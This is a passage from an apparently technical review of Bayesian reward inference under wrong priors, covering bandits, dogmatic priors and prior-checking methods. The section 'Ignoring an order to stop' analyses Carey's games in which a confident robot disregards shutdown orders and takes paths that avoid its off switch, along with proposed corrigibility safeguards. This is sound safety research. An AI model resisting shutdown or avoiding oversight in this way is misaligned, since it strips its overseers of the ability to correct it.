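This result depends on discounting. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), the optimal rule for discounted bandits can stop learning too early, but F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the optimal rule without discounting learns completely. Similarly, the robot's threshold falls to zero as γ approaches 1.

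#### A price that reveals nothing

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) analyses a seller who is unsure which of two demand models is correct. In one example, a customer offered the price p buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first model and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best prices are about 0.78 and 1.33 respectively. At a price of 1, half the customers buy under both models, so sales at that price do not help the seller learn which model is correct.

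Suppose the seller always charges the price that maximises expected revenue from the next customer. If the seller gives the second model a probability of 2/3, that price is exactly 1. The seller then learns nothing, so it keeps the same belief and charges 1 forever. This loses about 8% of the achievable revenue if the first model is true and 6% if the second is. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who starts with a different belief can also drift towards the uninformative price. In all these cases the prior gives both models substantial probability, so it is hardly wrong.

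The seller can fix this by using only prices at which the two models differ by some minimum amount. The belief then converges to the truth exponentially fast. Harrison and colleagues designed two variants of the short-sighted rule whose total expected loss stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

#### Decoys

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when a learner that never experiments gets stuck. The learner has a finite set of possible reward functions, one of which is true. It chooses the function that best fits past payoffs, then picks the option that function ranks highest. A decoy is a false function in the set that ranks a suboptimal option highest but correctly predicts that option's average payoff. Once the learner believes the decoy, it keeps choosing that option, and the payoffs keep confirming the belief.

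They prove that if a decoy exists and the learner starts with one sample of each option, it has a positive probability of forever choosing the option that is best under the decoy. Without a decoy, the learner's losses grow only logarithmically with time. The probability of getting stuck may be very small, since the proven lower limit shrinks exponentially with the number of options. But learners with good priors can have the same problem. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that the average losses of short-sighted Bayesian decision-makers grow in proportion to time even when the true payoffs are drawn from the prior they use.

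If the courier likes grass, the best route crosses the lawn, but the robot gets no feedback that would correct its false belief about the courier's taste. Slivkins and colleagues find that when rewards are linear in known features, varied situations can remove the need for deliberate experiments because they push the learner to try different options anyway. This helps only a learner that sees its payoffs. The robot doesn't see them, so it could deliver in a hundred districts without learning whether the courier likes grass.

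A learner's own behaviour may also reduce the evidence it gets without cutting it off entirely. This is one reason the taxi results of Cui and colleagues may not carry over to online learning, as they themselves warn. Their taxi kept choosing targets at random and often headed for roadblocks or parked cars. A taxi that already avoids both would rarely have the collisions it needs to learn which is worse.

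### A prior that makes experiments look dangerous

The robot expects a question to cost more than the answer is worth. A prior can also make a learner expect disaster from trying anything new. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs such a prior for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, so it doesn't rule out the true environment if that environment is computable. It takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward.

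To build what they call a dogmatic prior, Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary prior of this kind and any computable policy, however bad. They add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, the rewards drop to 0 permanently. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and scale the ordinary prior by ε/2, where ε is a small number.

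As long as the agent follows the policy, the added environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so the probability of the added environment stays at 1/(1 + ε). With rewards between 0 and 1, deviating from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so the agent sticks to the policy whenever it expects more than ε from it. If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that a single deviation would leave it with no further reward, and it follows any policy from which it expects an average reward above 0.01.

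For example, the agent might have to predict a sequence of bits, earning a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, even though random guessing would get half right. The agent still learns to predict the results of its own actions correctly, but it never finds out what other policies would earn.

Leike and Hutter extend the result from AIXI to Bayesian reinforcement learning agents in general, which can get stuck on any bandit option with a positive expected payoff. There are two notable exceptions. The first is an agent that cares only about the next reward. It succeeds at predicting sequences because threats to its future rewards don't affect its choices, although short-sightedness caused the trouble in the question example. The second is an agent whose planning horizon keeps growing, in an environment where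 it can always get back to any state. No mistake is permanent there, and the Bayes-optimal policy eventually performs as well as possible.

They call their own priors unnatural, so the theorem is weak evidence that a sensibly chosen prior will behave like this. It does show that assigning positive probability to the truth doesn't guarantee good decisions, even with unlimited time.

#### Making the learner explore

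The usual remedy is to make the learner explore more than its current beliefs justify. Leike and Hutter cite BayesExp, an algorithm that adds phases of exploration and whose average performance approaches the optimum whatever the prior. They warn that the algorithm has to take actions even when its information shows they are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as another remedy. A Thompson sampler draws one possibility at random from its posterior and, for one or more rounds, acts as if it were true. The delivery robot would then take the pavement about once in 1,000 trips, but it would learn nothing from those trips because it can't see its payoffs. Exploration has to produce evidence about the reward, which for this robot means asking or watching. If it had to ask before a random 1% of trips,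 it would spend an average of 0.0001 per trip and get its first answer after about 100 trips.

A designer can also pay the learner for information. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, do this for a learner that shows a person two stretches of behaviour in each episode and hears which one the person prefers. It chooses its behaviour to maximise

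expected value + (λ/2) × expected information,

where λ is a number that the designer sets. The information is the amount by which the learner expects the feedback to reduce its uncertainty.

The same bonus could get the delivery robot to ask, unless its prior is very wrong. At a prior probability of 0.001, the expected information from an answer is 0.0079 nats. A robot that considers only the current trip gains 0.002 from the answer and loses 0.01 by asking, so it asks if λ is above about 2. At a prior probability of one in a million, the expected information drops to 0.000015 nats, and λ would have to be about 1,350. A learner that is falsely certain expects to learn almost nothing, so the bonus shrinks when the robot needs it most. Qi and colleagues prove that their learner's loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, but their result averages over the prior and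 assumes that the prior is correct.

### How much a slightly wrong prior costs a Thompson sampler

Simchowitz and colleagues derived a bound for a prior P′ that misdescribes a population whose true distribution is P. It compares two Thompson samplers, one that uses P as its prior and one that uses P′. If the average payoffs of the best and worst options never differ by more than B, their expected total rewards over H rounds differ by at most

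2 × H² × TV(P, P′) × B,

where TV is the total variation distance. The number of rounds enters twice. In each round, the wrong prior changes the chosen action with a probability of at most 2 × TV, so the chance that it changes anything within H rounds is at most 2 × H × TV. Once the two learners have diverged, the difference may cost up to B in each of the H rounds.

The square is provably unavoidable in the worst case. When there are far more options than rounds and the distance between the priors is small enough, some pairs of priors produce a difference of nearly H² × TV/2 for payoffs between 0 and 1. The upper bound is then at most about four times too large.

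The bound is useful only for short tasks or very accurate priors, because no learner can lose more than H × B in total. With a distance of 0.001, the bound is 0.2 × B over 10 rounds, but it reaches H × B at 500 rounds. The delivery firm's two priors are 0.4 apart, so the bound exceeds H × B by the second round.

The bound also covers only the average loss across the population. Suppose one courier in 1,000 dislikes grass and the prior excludes such couriers. The distance between the priors is only 0.001, so the bound on average loss over 10 rounds is small, but the excluded courier still gets the wrong route every time.

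Ten rounds may not be enough to make up for a poor prior. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated ten-round tasks with six options whose payoffs were correlated. One learner worked out the average payoffs from earlier tasks but wrongly assumed that the options were unrelated. Its performance levelled off well below that of a learner that had also learned the correlations.

For very long tasks, they expect a grain of truth in the prior to be enough, reasoning that Bayesian algorithms should eventually find the best policy. The robot that never asks shows that whether it is enough depends on the algorithm. Their bound doesn't cover that robot, because the bound applies only when small changes in belief cause only small changes in behaviour. A robot with γ = 0.8 asks on its first day if its prior probability is slightly above 0.001 and never asks if it is slightly below.

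### Ignoring an order to stop

An order to shut down is also evidence, and a learner that is confident enough may disregard it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies this in a supervision game. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a person's reward while working out what that reward is. In the supervision game, the person recommends an action at each step and the robot decides whether to take it. The robot's formula for the reward contains a number, θ, that only the person knows. Carey adds the possibility that the programmers got the formula wrong.

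In his first game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action gives a reward of 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The other action always gives a reward of 1. In 10% of cases, the robot's formula for the first action has a sign error and reads 2 + 52θ. A robot with this error calculates that the first action's reward is either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends. In half of these cases, or 5% of all games, the reward is actually −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value of the game, which is −1.05 even if the person's recommendations are perfect.

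An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects to lose at least 2 units of reward by shutting down. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey, the person can secure an expected value of 0.9. But the faulty robot will take a path on which nobody can switch it off if one is available. Carey also tries compensating the robot for the reward it gives up by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it even slightly increases that reward.

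#### Does a wrong prior do the same damage?

Carey remarks that, with a trivial change to the games, an erroneous prior would cause the same problems. This is true for a game that ends after one decision. Carey also says that the robot's posterior will not converge to the true value, which is too strong if the prior gives that value nonzero probability.

For example, suppose θ is 1, so the person orders the robot to stop, and stopping is worth 0. The robot assumes that the person gives the wrong order 0.5% of the time, which is about the most that Carey's assumptions allow. If its formula is correct, each order to stop multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by 199. The table shows the value the robot expects from carrying on. The robot stops once this value is negative.

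| Orders to stop | Correct formula, prior 1 in 2 | Correct formula, prior 1 in 100,000 | Correct formula, prior zero | Sign error, prior 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −24 | 2.0 | 2 | 28 |
| 1 | −49.7 | 1.9 | 2 | 28 |
| 2 | −50.0 | −12.8 | 2 | 28 |
| 3 | −50.0 | −49.3 | 2 | 28 |

With the sign error, the robot thinks that carrying on is best whether θ is 0 or 1. It therefore treats an order to stop as a slip that is equally likely in both cases, so the order carries no information about θ and the robot never changes its mind. Excluding a reward from the prior has the same result, but if that reward has a prior probability of 1 in 100,000, two orders are enough to change the robot's mind.

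The second order has to arrive in time. In Carey's game, the robot would ignore the first order, the person would lose 50, and the game would end before the person could give another. The orders also have to be separate pieces of evidence. If the robot suspects that a confused person would repeat the same mistake, it learns little from the second order.

The robot may also arrange not to hear any orders. If its prior probability for θ = 1 is 1 in 1,000, hearing one order is worth about 0.04 to it, so it will avoid the off switch if it gains more than that by doing so. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, a single order wouldn't change its decision, so it will avoid the switch for any benefit. Its prior then stays wrong permanently, as the delivery robot's did, even though two orders could have corrected it.

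#### What the reassuring theorems assume

Carey was responding to two more optimistic results from 2017. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved that a robot uncertain about the person's reward has an incentive to follow the person's instructions if those instructions are optimal. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when a robot departs from the person's recommendations, the person does at least as well on average as if the robot had followed them. Carey explains that this second theorem assumes the robot has the correct posterior over θ.

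The theorems depend mainly on the assumption that the robot's posterior is correct. A robot disobeys only if it expects the person to gain from it, and a correct posterior makes that expectation right on average. A correct posterior requires a correct reward formula, a correct model of how people give orders, and a prior that matches how often each value of θ really occurs. It is not enough for the prior to give the true value a positive probability. If θ is really 1 half the time and the robot's prior for that value is 1 in 100,000, the robot expects a gain of 1.9 from ignoring the first order to stop, but the person loses an average of 49.7. The theorems and Carey's games are therefore consistent, but they differ on whether designers can count on a correct posterior.

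Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps, then checks how well its model predicted the person's recommendations, and defers permanently if the predictions were poor. In a longer game this would catch the sign error, because the faulty robot expects the person to order it to stop only 0.5% of the time. If the truth were improbable under the prior rather than impossible, evidence from the trial period would correct the prior. Carey gives a case where the check fails. A robot that can't tell a better action from a worse one treats them as the same action, so it correctly predicts that the person will choose that action every time, and then always performs the worse one.

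#### Obedience that doesn't depend on the prior

In later work, *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) try to make obedience independent of what the robot believes about the reward. They define three conditions: the robot shuts down whenever the person requests it, it makes sure that the person requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and shutting it down leaves the person, on average, no worse off than a neutral baseline. They prove that a robot that meets all three does no harm on average. None of the conditions is stated in terms of a prior, but somebody has to supervise the robot constantly.

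*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the robot a separate reward for deferring to the person and weights it much more heavily than the reward for its task. If the task reward stays within known limits and the weights are far enough apart, the robot always waits for the person's decision in a one-step game. A mistaken prior about the task can't change that, because no task reward within those limits is large enough to outweigh deference. When the robot has to learn these rewards from data, the guarantee weakens to an upper bound on the probability of failure. That bound grows with the error in the learned rewards, so a sign error in the reward for deference would still be serious.

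A separate reward for deference also avoids a problem that Nayebi attributes to Garber and colleagues (2025). In off-switch games where the person and the robot each see only part of the situation, giving the person more information can make an ordinary reward-maximising robot less willing to wait for the person's decision.

A robot that always waits also keeps receiving evidence. The delivery robot would ask before every trip, even when almost certain of the answer, and the answers would correct its prior on the first day. If it never stopped asking, it would keep losing 0.01 per trip to get answers it could already predict.

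## Choosing and checking a prior so that data can correct it

Several of the failures described so far result from choices made before the first observation, such as how wide to make the prior, where to bound it and which features to include. Different choices would have made the same mistakes much easier to correct.

### Mixing in a broad prior

A designer who is confident but may be wrong can give 99% of the prior probability to a narrow distribution and 1% to a broad one. The mixture then gives any set of observed choices at least 1% of the probability that the broad distribution alone would give them, so its log probability is never more than ln 100 = 4.6 nats lower. For the courier with two equally long routes, where each trip adds 0.462 nats, that difference equals the evidence from about ten trips. If the narrow distribution was right, using the mixture instead lowers the log probability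 by at most 0.01 nats.

One earlier observer had a Gaussian prior with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.5. The true aversion was 1, and the prior's pull took about 580 trips to fall below 0.1. Suppose this observer gives 1% of the prior's weight to a second Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2. If the courier takes the pavement exactly as often as expected for an aversion of 1, the broad Gaussian's share of the posterior rises from 1% to about half after ten trips, and to about 99% after 30. The pull falls below 0.1 after about 36 trips, as it would have with the broad prior alone.

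Mixing in the same 1%, here of a fifty-fifty prior, raises the delivery robot's prior probability that the courier dislikes grass from 0.001 to 0.006. That is enough for the robot to ask its question at any discount factor when the penalty for asking is 0.01. If the penalty were 0.05, a robot with γ = 0.5 would still never ask.

The broad part has to include the true reward. If both parts are distributions over the time weight alone, the mixture still can't represent a dislike of lawns.

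### Heavy tails

A single distribution with heavy tails has a similar effect. For a Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails, the slope of the log-prior has size

2(a − m) / ( s² + (a − m)² ),

which, unlike the slope for a Gaussian or a Laplace distribution, shrinks once the estimate a is far from the centre m. Half the probability lies within a distance s of the centre. With m = −2 and s = 0.5, the pull falls below 0.1 after about 33 trips, compared with 141 for the Laplace prior and 580 for the Gaussian. With the centre at −20 it would take only about five.

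Heavy-tailed priors do harm when the choices give little information about the reward's size, as with the courier whose β is 10. After a long run of pavement trips, the posterior keeps the Cauchy prior's upper tail, so the posterior mean is infinite. A learner that plans with the posterior mean reward, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend, then has no usable estimate. A Gaussian prior would give a finite mean, although the prior would largely determine it.

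### Learning the prior from several people

In a hierarchical prior, the centre and width are themselves unknown and have their own distribution, called the hyperprior. Suppose the aversions of a firm's couriers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the observer watches 20 couriers for 100 trips each. The estimate of each courier's aversion is off by about 0.23, and the average of the 20 estimates is typically within about 0.12 of the firm's mean. The observer then starts on the 21st courier with nearly the right centre and width, provided the hyperprior was broad enough to include them.

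*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) tested a hierarchical prior on random decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration per task. Policies based on this prior lost less value than those from a simpler model without it, and the advantage grew with the number of tasks. The simpler model slowly got worse as tasks were added because it assumed that all the demonstrations shared one reward. The simulation drew the true rewards from the same kind of hierarchy that the learner assumed, so the results don't show what happens when the hierarchy is wrong.

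The person's reliability, β, can have a prior too. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, gave β a gamma prior, which covers all positive numbers, and inferred β together with the reward. In the multitask paper they also required the rewards of all states to be non-negative and sum to one, so that a change in β can't offset a change in the reward's scale. This excludes no behaviour in a task that never ends, because the observer can shift and rescale any non-constant reward into this form and adjust β to match.

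A prior that is accurate for a population can still give very little probability to an unusual person's true reward. If the 21st courier likes grass, with an aversion of −2, and the prior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, it takes about 1,060 trips to bring the estimate within 0.1 of the true value. One remedy is to allow for several groups. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method that clusters trajectories and gives each cluster its own reward, without fixing the number of clusters in advance.

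### Priors from related tasks

Other methods learn a prior from tasks that resemble the new one. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learns a centre for the reward parameters and penalises the squared distance from it. This amounts to a Gaussian prior with a learned centre, but the designer sets the width, so the related tasks can correct a wrong centre but not a width that is too narrow. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) describes methods that have no explicit width and learn only a starting point for the reward, which they adapt to a new task in a single step.

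*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) learns both the centre and the width of a prior over Q-values instead of rewards, and widens the prior to allow for errors in the estimated width. Such errors are common when there are few tasks. Even if the observer knows the aversions of five couriers exactly, the estimated standard deviation has a 9% chance of being less than half the true one. The prior would then count for more than four times as many imaginary trips as it should.

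### Priors from language models

A designer can also describe the features to a language model and ask for a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. Most published tests of this approach are on other statistical problems, and their results for the standard deviations are poor. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as disease rates and average salaries, and to give 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning effort didn't consistently help.

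If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, coverage of 44% means that the stated standard deviation is 3.4 times too small, and coverage of 9% means that it is 17 times too small. A prior with that fault would count for 11 to 300 times as many imaginary observations as it should. Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the intervals by widening them by a factor learned from questions with known answers. Designers of reward priors seldom know anyone's true weights, so they have little data for learning such a factor.

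Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested priors from language models in ordinary regression problems. With 20 data points, centring the prior where the language model suggested improved predictions on six of 18 problems by 1.7% to 7.4%, compared with the best standard prior centred on zero. It made little difference on eight problems and worsened predictions on four by 8.8% to 57%.

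The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer, because the errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and models from different companies. A designer who treated the 20 answers as independent evidence would make the prior about 4.5 times narrower without making it more accurate. Much of the shared error arose because the models' answers described how each feature relates to the outcome on its own, not with the other features held fixed. In the courier's case, couriers often cross lawns to save time, and a model's answer might wrongly imply that they hardly mind grass.

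Zou and Liu also shuffled the descriptions of the features to mislead the model. In the worst case, where the feature names themselves were uninformative, the resulting prior gave a prediction error 53% higher than a plain Gaussian centred on zero. A mixture of the two priors, weighted by how well each explained the data, limited the increase to 7.9%. Estimating the prior's width from the data limited it to 8.6%.

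That second method chooses the width under which the observed data are most probable. For an observer whose prior mean is −2 when the choices suggest a value of 1, this width is about 3, and the pull falls below 0.1 after about 17 trips. But the method uses the data twice, once to set the prior and once to update it, and its posteriors can be too narrow. In the 20-point regressions, its 90% intervals contained only 33% to 71% of the true coefficients.

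#### When a language model writes the reward

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, had GPT-5 write whole reward functions for simulated robots. The learner keeps this reward as a fixed prior and adds a correction learned from comparisons between pairs of movements. For a two-legged walker, GPT-5's reward gave up to 1 point for speed and up to 1 for posture and height, so a walker could get half the maximum by standing still. The comparisons still corrected this, but the walker learned more slowly than with a handwritten prior that only rewarded an upright torso. On the robot-arm tasks, GPT-5's priors led to the fastest learning.

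They also reversed the sign of a helpful prior. The learner still reached a 100% success rate at pressing a button. It also overcame the reversed prior when unlocking a door, but this took longer than a standard method took to learn the task with no prior.

Cao and colleagues derive their method from a Gaussian prior centred on the starting reward, which allows corrections of any size. Their implementation replaces the Gaussian with a hard cap that keeps the correction for each step between −1 and 1. If the starting reward puts the worse of two steps ahead by more than 2, no number of comparisons can reverse their order, so the true reward is excluded. They rescale large starting rewards to guard against this.

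### Checking a prior before and after the data

#### Simulate behaviour from the prior

Before observing anyone, a designer can draw weights from the prior, simulate choices and check whether a person might plausibly make them. With the uniform prior on w_lawn from −2 to 2, w_time = −1 and β = 1, every simulated courier takes the original shortcut, which saves two minutes, on 50% to 98% of trips. If the designer thinks some couriers mostly keep to the pavement, this prior wrongly excludes them.

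The simulation can also show that a vague prior implies strong predictions about behavior. For example, if two routes are equally long and the prior on the aversion is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, 77% of the simulated couriers take one route on more than 95% of their trips. With a standard deviation of 2, only 14% do. Lazzati and Metelli remove a related bias by using priors that treat all policies equally.

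*Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) measures the conflict between prior and data by the KL divergence between the prior and a normal distribution around the estimate from the data alone. After 100 trips by a courier with an aversion of 1, the divergence is about 18 nats for the prior with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.5, and 2.8 nats if the standard deviation is 2. The divergence is infinite for every prior with bounded support, even if that support includes the true reward, so it can't show whether a prior excludes the true reward.

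#### Rerun the inference under other priors

Once data are available, the designer can repeat the inference under several priors and compare the estimates as observations accumulate. The two Gaussian priors centred on −2 gave estimates 1.58 apart after 10 trips, 0.43 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. Shrinking disagreement like this means that the prior's influence is fading. The three observers of the one-minute shortcut, by contrast, never agree on the sum of lawn aversion and time cost, because the choices reveal only the difference between them.

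Comparing the posteriors from two priors at one sample size is less informative than comparing them at several. *LLM-BI* (2025) ran a regression on 100 data points, once with a handwritten prior and once with a prior written by a language model, and got nearly identical posteriors. The two priors differed only slightly, so a prior centred far away might have led to a different posterior. Rerunning the inference on half the data requires no new data and shows whether the gap between the posteriors narrows as the sample grows.

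Two observers can agree on a wrong answer. If the courier's true w_lawn is −3 but both observers' priors stop at −2, they will agree on −2.

#### Compare predicted with observed choices

This comparison can reveal errors that reruns miss. The observers who agree on −2 expect the courier to take the shortcut on half the trips, but the courier takes it on 27%. The designer should make the comparison separately for each kind of situation, because the learner that accounted only for time still predicted the overall share correctly when half the trips had a lawn. Holding back some kinds of situation from the inference also helps. For example, trips on which the lawn saves three minutes would expose the 60% habit that stays hidden when the routes are equally long.

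The table combines the last two checks.

| Estimates under different priors | Predictions | Likely cause | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree less and less | Good or improving | The prior is washing out | More of the same data |
| Keep disagreeing | Good | Several rewards explain the behaviour equally well | New kinds of situation |
| Agree | Poor | An excluded reward or a wrong choice model | Wider support, more features or another choice model |
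| Agree | Good | The reward may be right, or wrong in ways that these situations hide | Predictions for new situations |

Persistent disagreement can also mean that evidence has stopped arriving, as with the robot that never asks, or is arriving very slowly, as with the courier whose β is 10. Counting the informative observations helps distinguish these cases.

### A robot that doubts all its hypotheses

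A robot can run a version of the predictive check while it learns. Standard Bayesian methods find the hypothesis that best explains a person's behavior. Bobu and colleagues infer β along with the weights, so the robot can also check whether any hypothesis explains the behavior well. If the person looks almost random even under the best weights, the robot's hypotheses are probably missing something.

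The weights must have a fixed length, because doubling them has the same effect as doubling β. For demonstrations, the robot computes the posterior over all 171 combinations of 19 directions for the weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When most of the probability is on low values of β whatever the weights, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or disregard the input. Even if it does neither, it learns less about the weights from that input. At β = 0, the model predicts the same random behaviour for all weights, so the input leaves the prior over them unchanged.

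#### Demonstrations

Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the right weights with high confidence. The best single demonstration gave a β of about 100, but all twelve together gave about 1 because two passed too close to the laptop.

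When people instead kept the cup away from their own body, which none of the robot's features represented, the posterior spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β. This worked less well from a different starting position, where some paths that avoided the body also avoided the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

A robot can also fail to recognise a feature that is already on its list. When asked to keep the cup near the table, most people lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once. The robot could identify the right weights from all twelve demonstrations together, but not from a single one.

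#### Corrections

People can also push the robot while it moves. The robot then has to react at once, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They compare the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / ( 2λ × ( ‖push‖² − ‖gentlest push‖² ) ),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ says how much people dislike effort. A push straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so β is high. If the person pushes mostly sideways, much of the effort has no purpose that the robot knows about, and β is low.

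From earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, the robot has learned how β relates to the probability q that its features explain a push. It then updates its weights, which here measure costs, by

new weights = old weights − α × q × (features after the push − features before).

The usual method sets q to 1, and so treats every push as a statement about the features on the list.

In a study with another twelve people, each person corrected the arm in four tasks under both methods. In two of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that the person was correcting, either the cup's angle or its height above the table. In those tasks, the new method ended significantly closer to the desired movement (p = 0.001), and its weights moved around less along the way. When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning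 with the new method, but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. This fits the method's design, which protects the robot's existing beliefs but does not teach it the missing feature.

#### What low confidence can't reveal

Bobu and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their work to be that a missing feature can look like slight noise. For example, the courier loses 1 per minute and 2 per lawn crossing. If a quarter of the trips offer a lawn shortcut that saves a minute, a learner that knows only about time and infers β will estimate a time weight of −1 and a β of 0.47. It would reach the same estimates for a somewhat careless courier who doesn't mind crossing lawns at all.

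As they acknowledge, their method also can't determine whether low confidence comes from a missing feature or from a person who doesn't follow the Boltzmann model. A robot that responds by ignoring the person may therefore discard good evidence about the features it does model.

### Adding features

When every hypothesis fits badly, Bobu and colleagues suggest switching to a larger hypothesis space, which takes more data and computation. They leave this to future work, but the courier example gives an idea of how much more is needed.

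An unnecessary feature slows learning most when it nearly always occurs together with one that matters. Suppose half the trips offer a lawn shortcut that saves a minute, the other half offer two pavement routes that differ by a minute, and the courier doesn't care about grass. With β = 1 and a true time cost of 1 per minute, an observer who considers only time learns from every trip and needs about 510 trips to estimate the time cost to within 0.1. An observer who also estimates a lawn weight can't separate the effects of time and grass on the lawn trips, so they learn the time cost only from the other half and need about 1,020 trips. If 90% of trips had a lawn, they would need about 5,100.

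Leaving out a feature that matters does more harm in the long run, because no number of trips can correct it. The designer can hedge here too, by giving 99% of the prior probability to rewards without the lawn feature and 1% to rewards with it. If the courier loses 2 per crossing, the model with the feature gains 0.11 nats per trip and overcomes the prior odds against it after about 40 trips, or somewhat more because the data also have to determine the size of the lawn weight. This works only for features that someone has thought of and recorded.

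A very flexible reward, such as one with a separate number for every state, needs no list of features. But the inferred reward then depends more on the prior, and the next omission is harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues point out that in a rich enough hypothesis space, some hypothesis will explain almost any single demonstration, and that only many varied demonstrations can show that no hypothesis explains them all.
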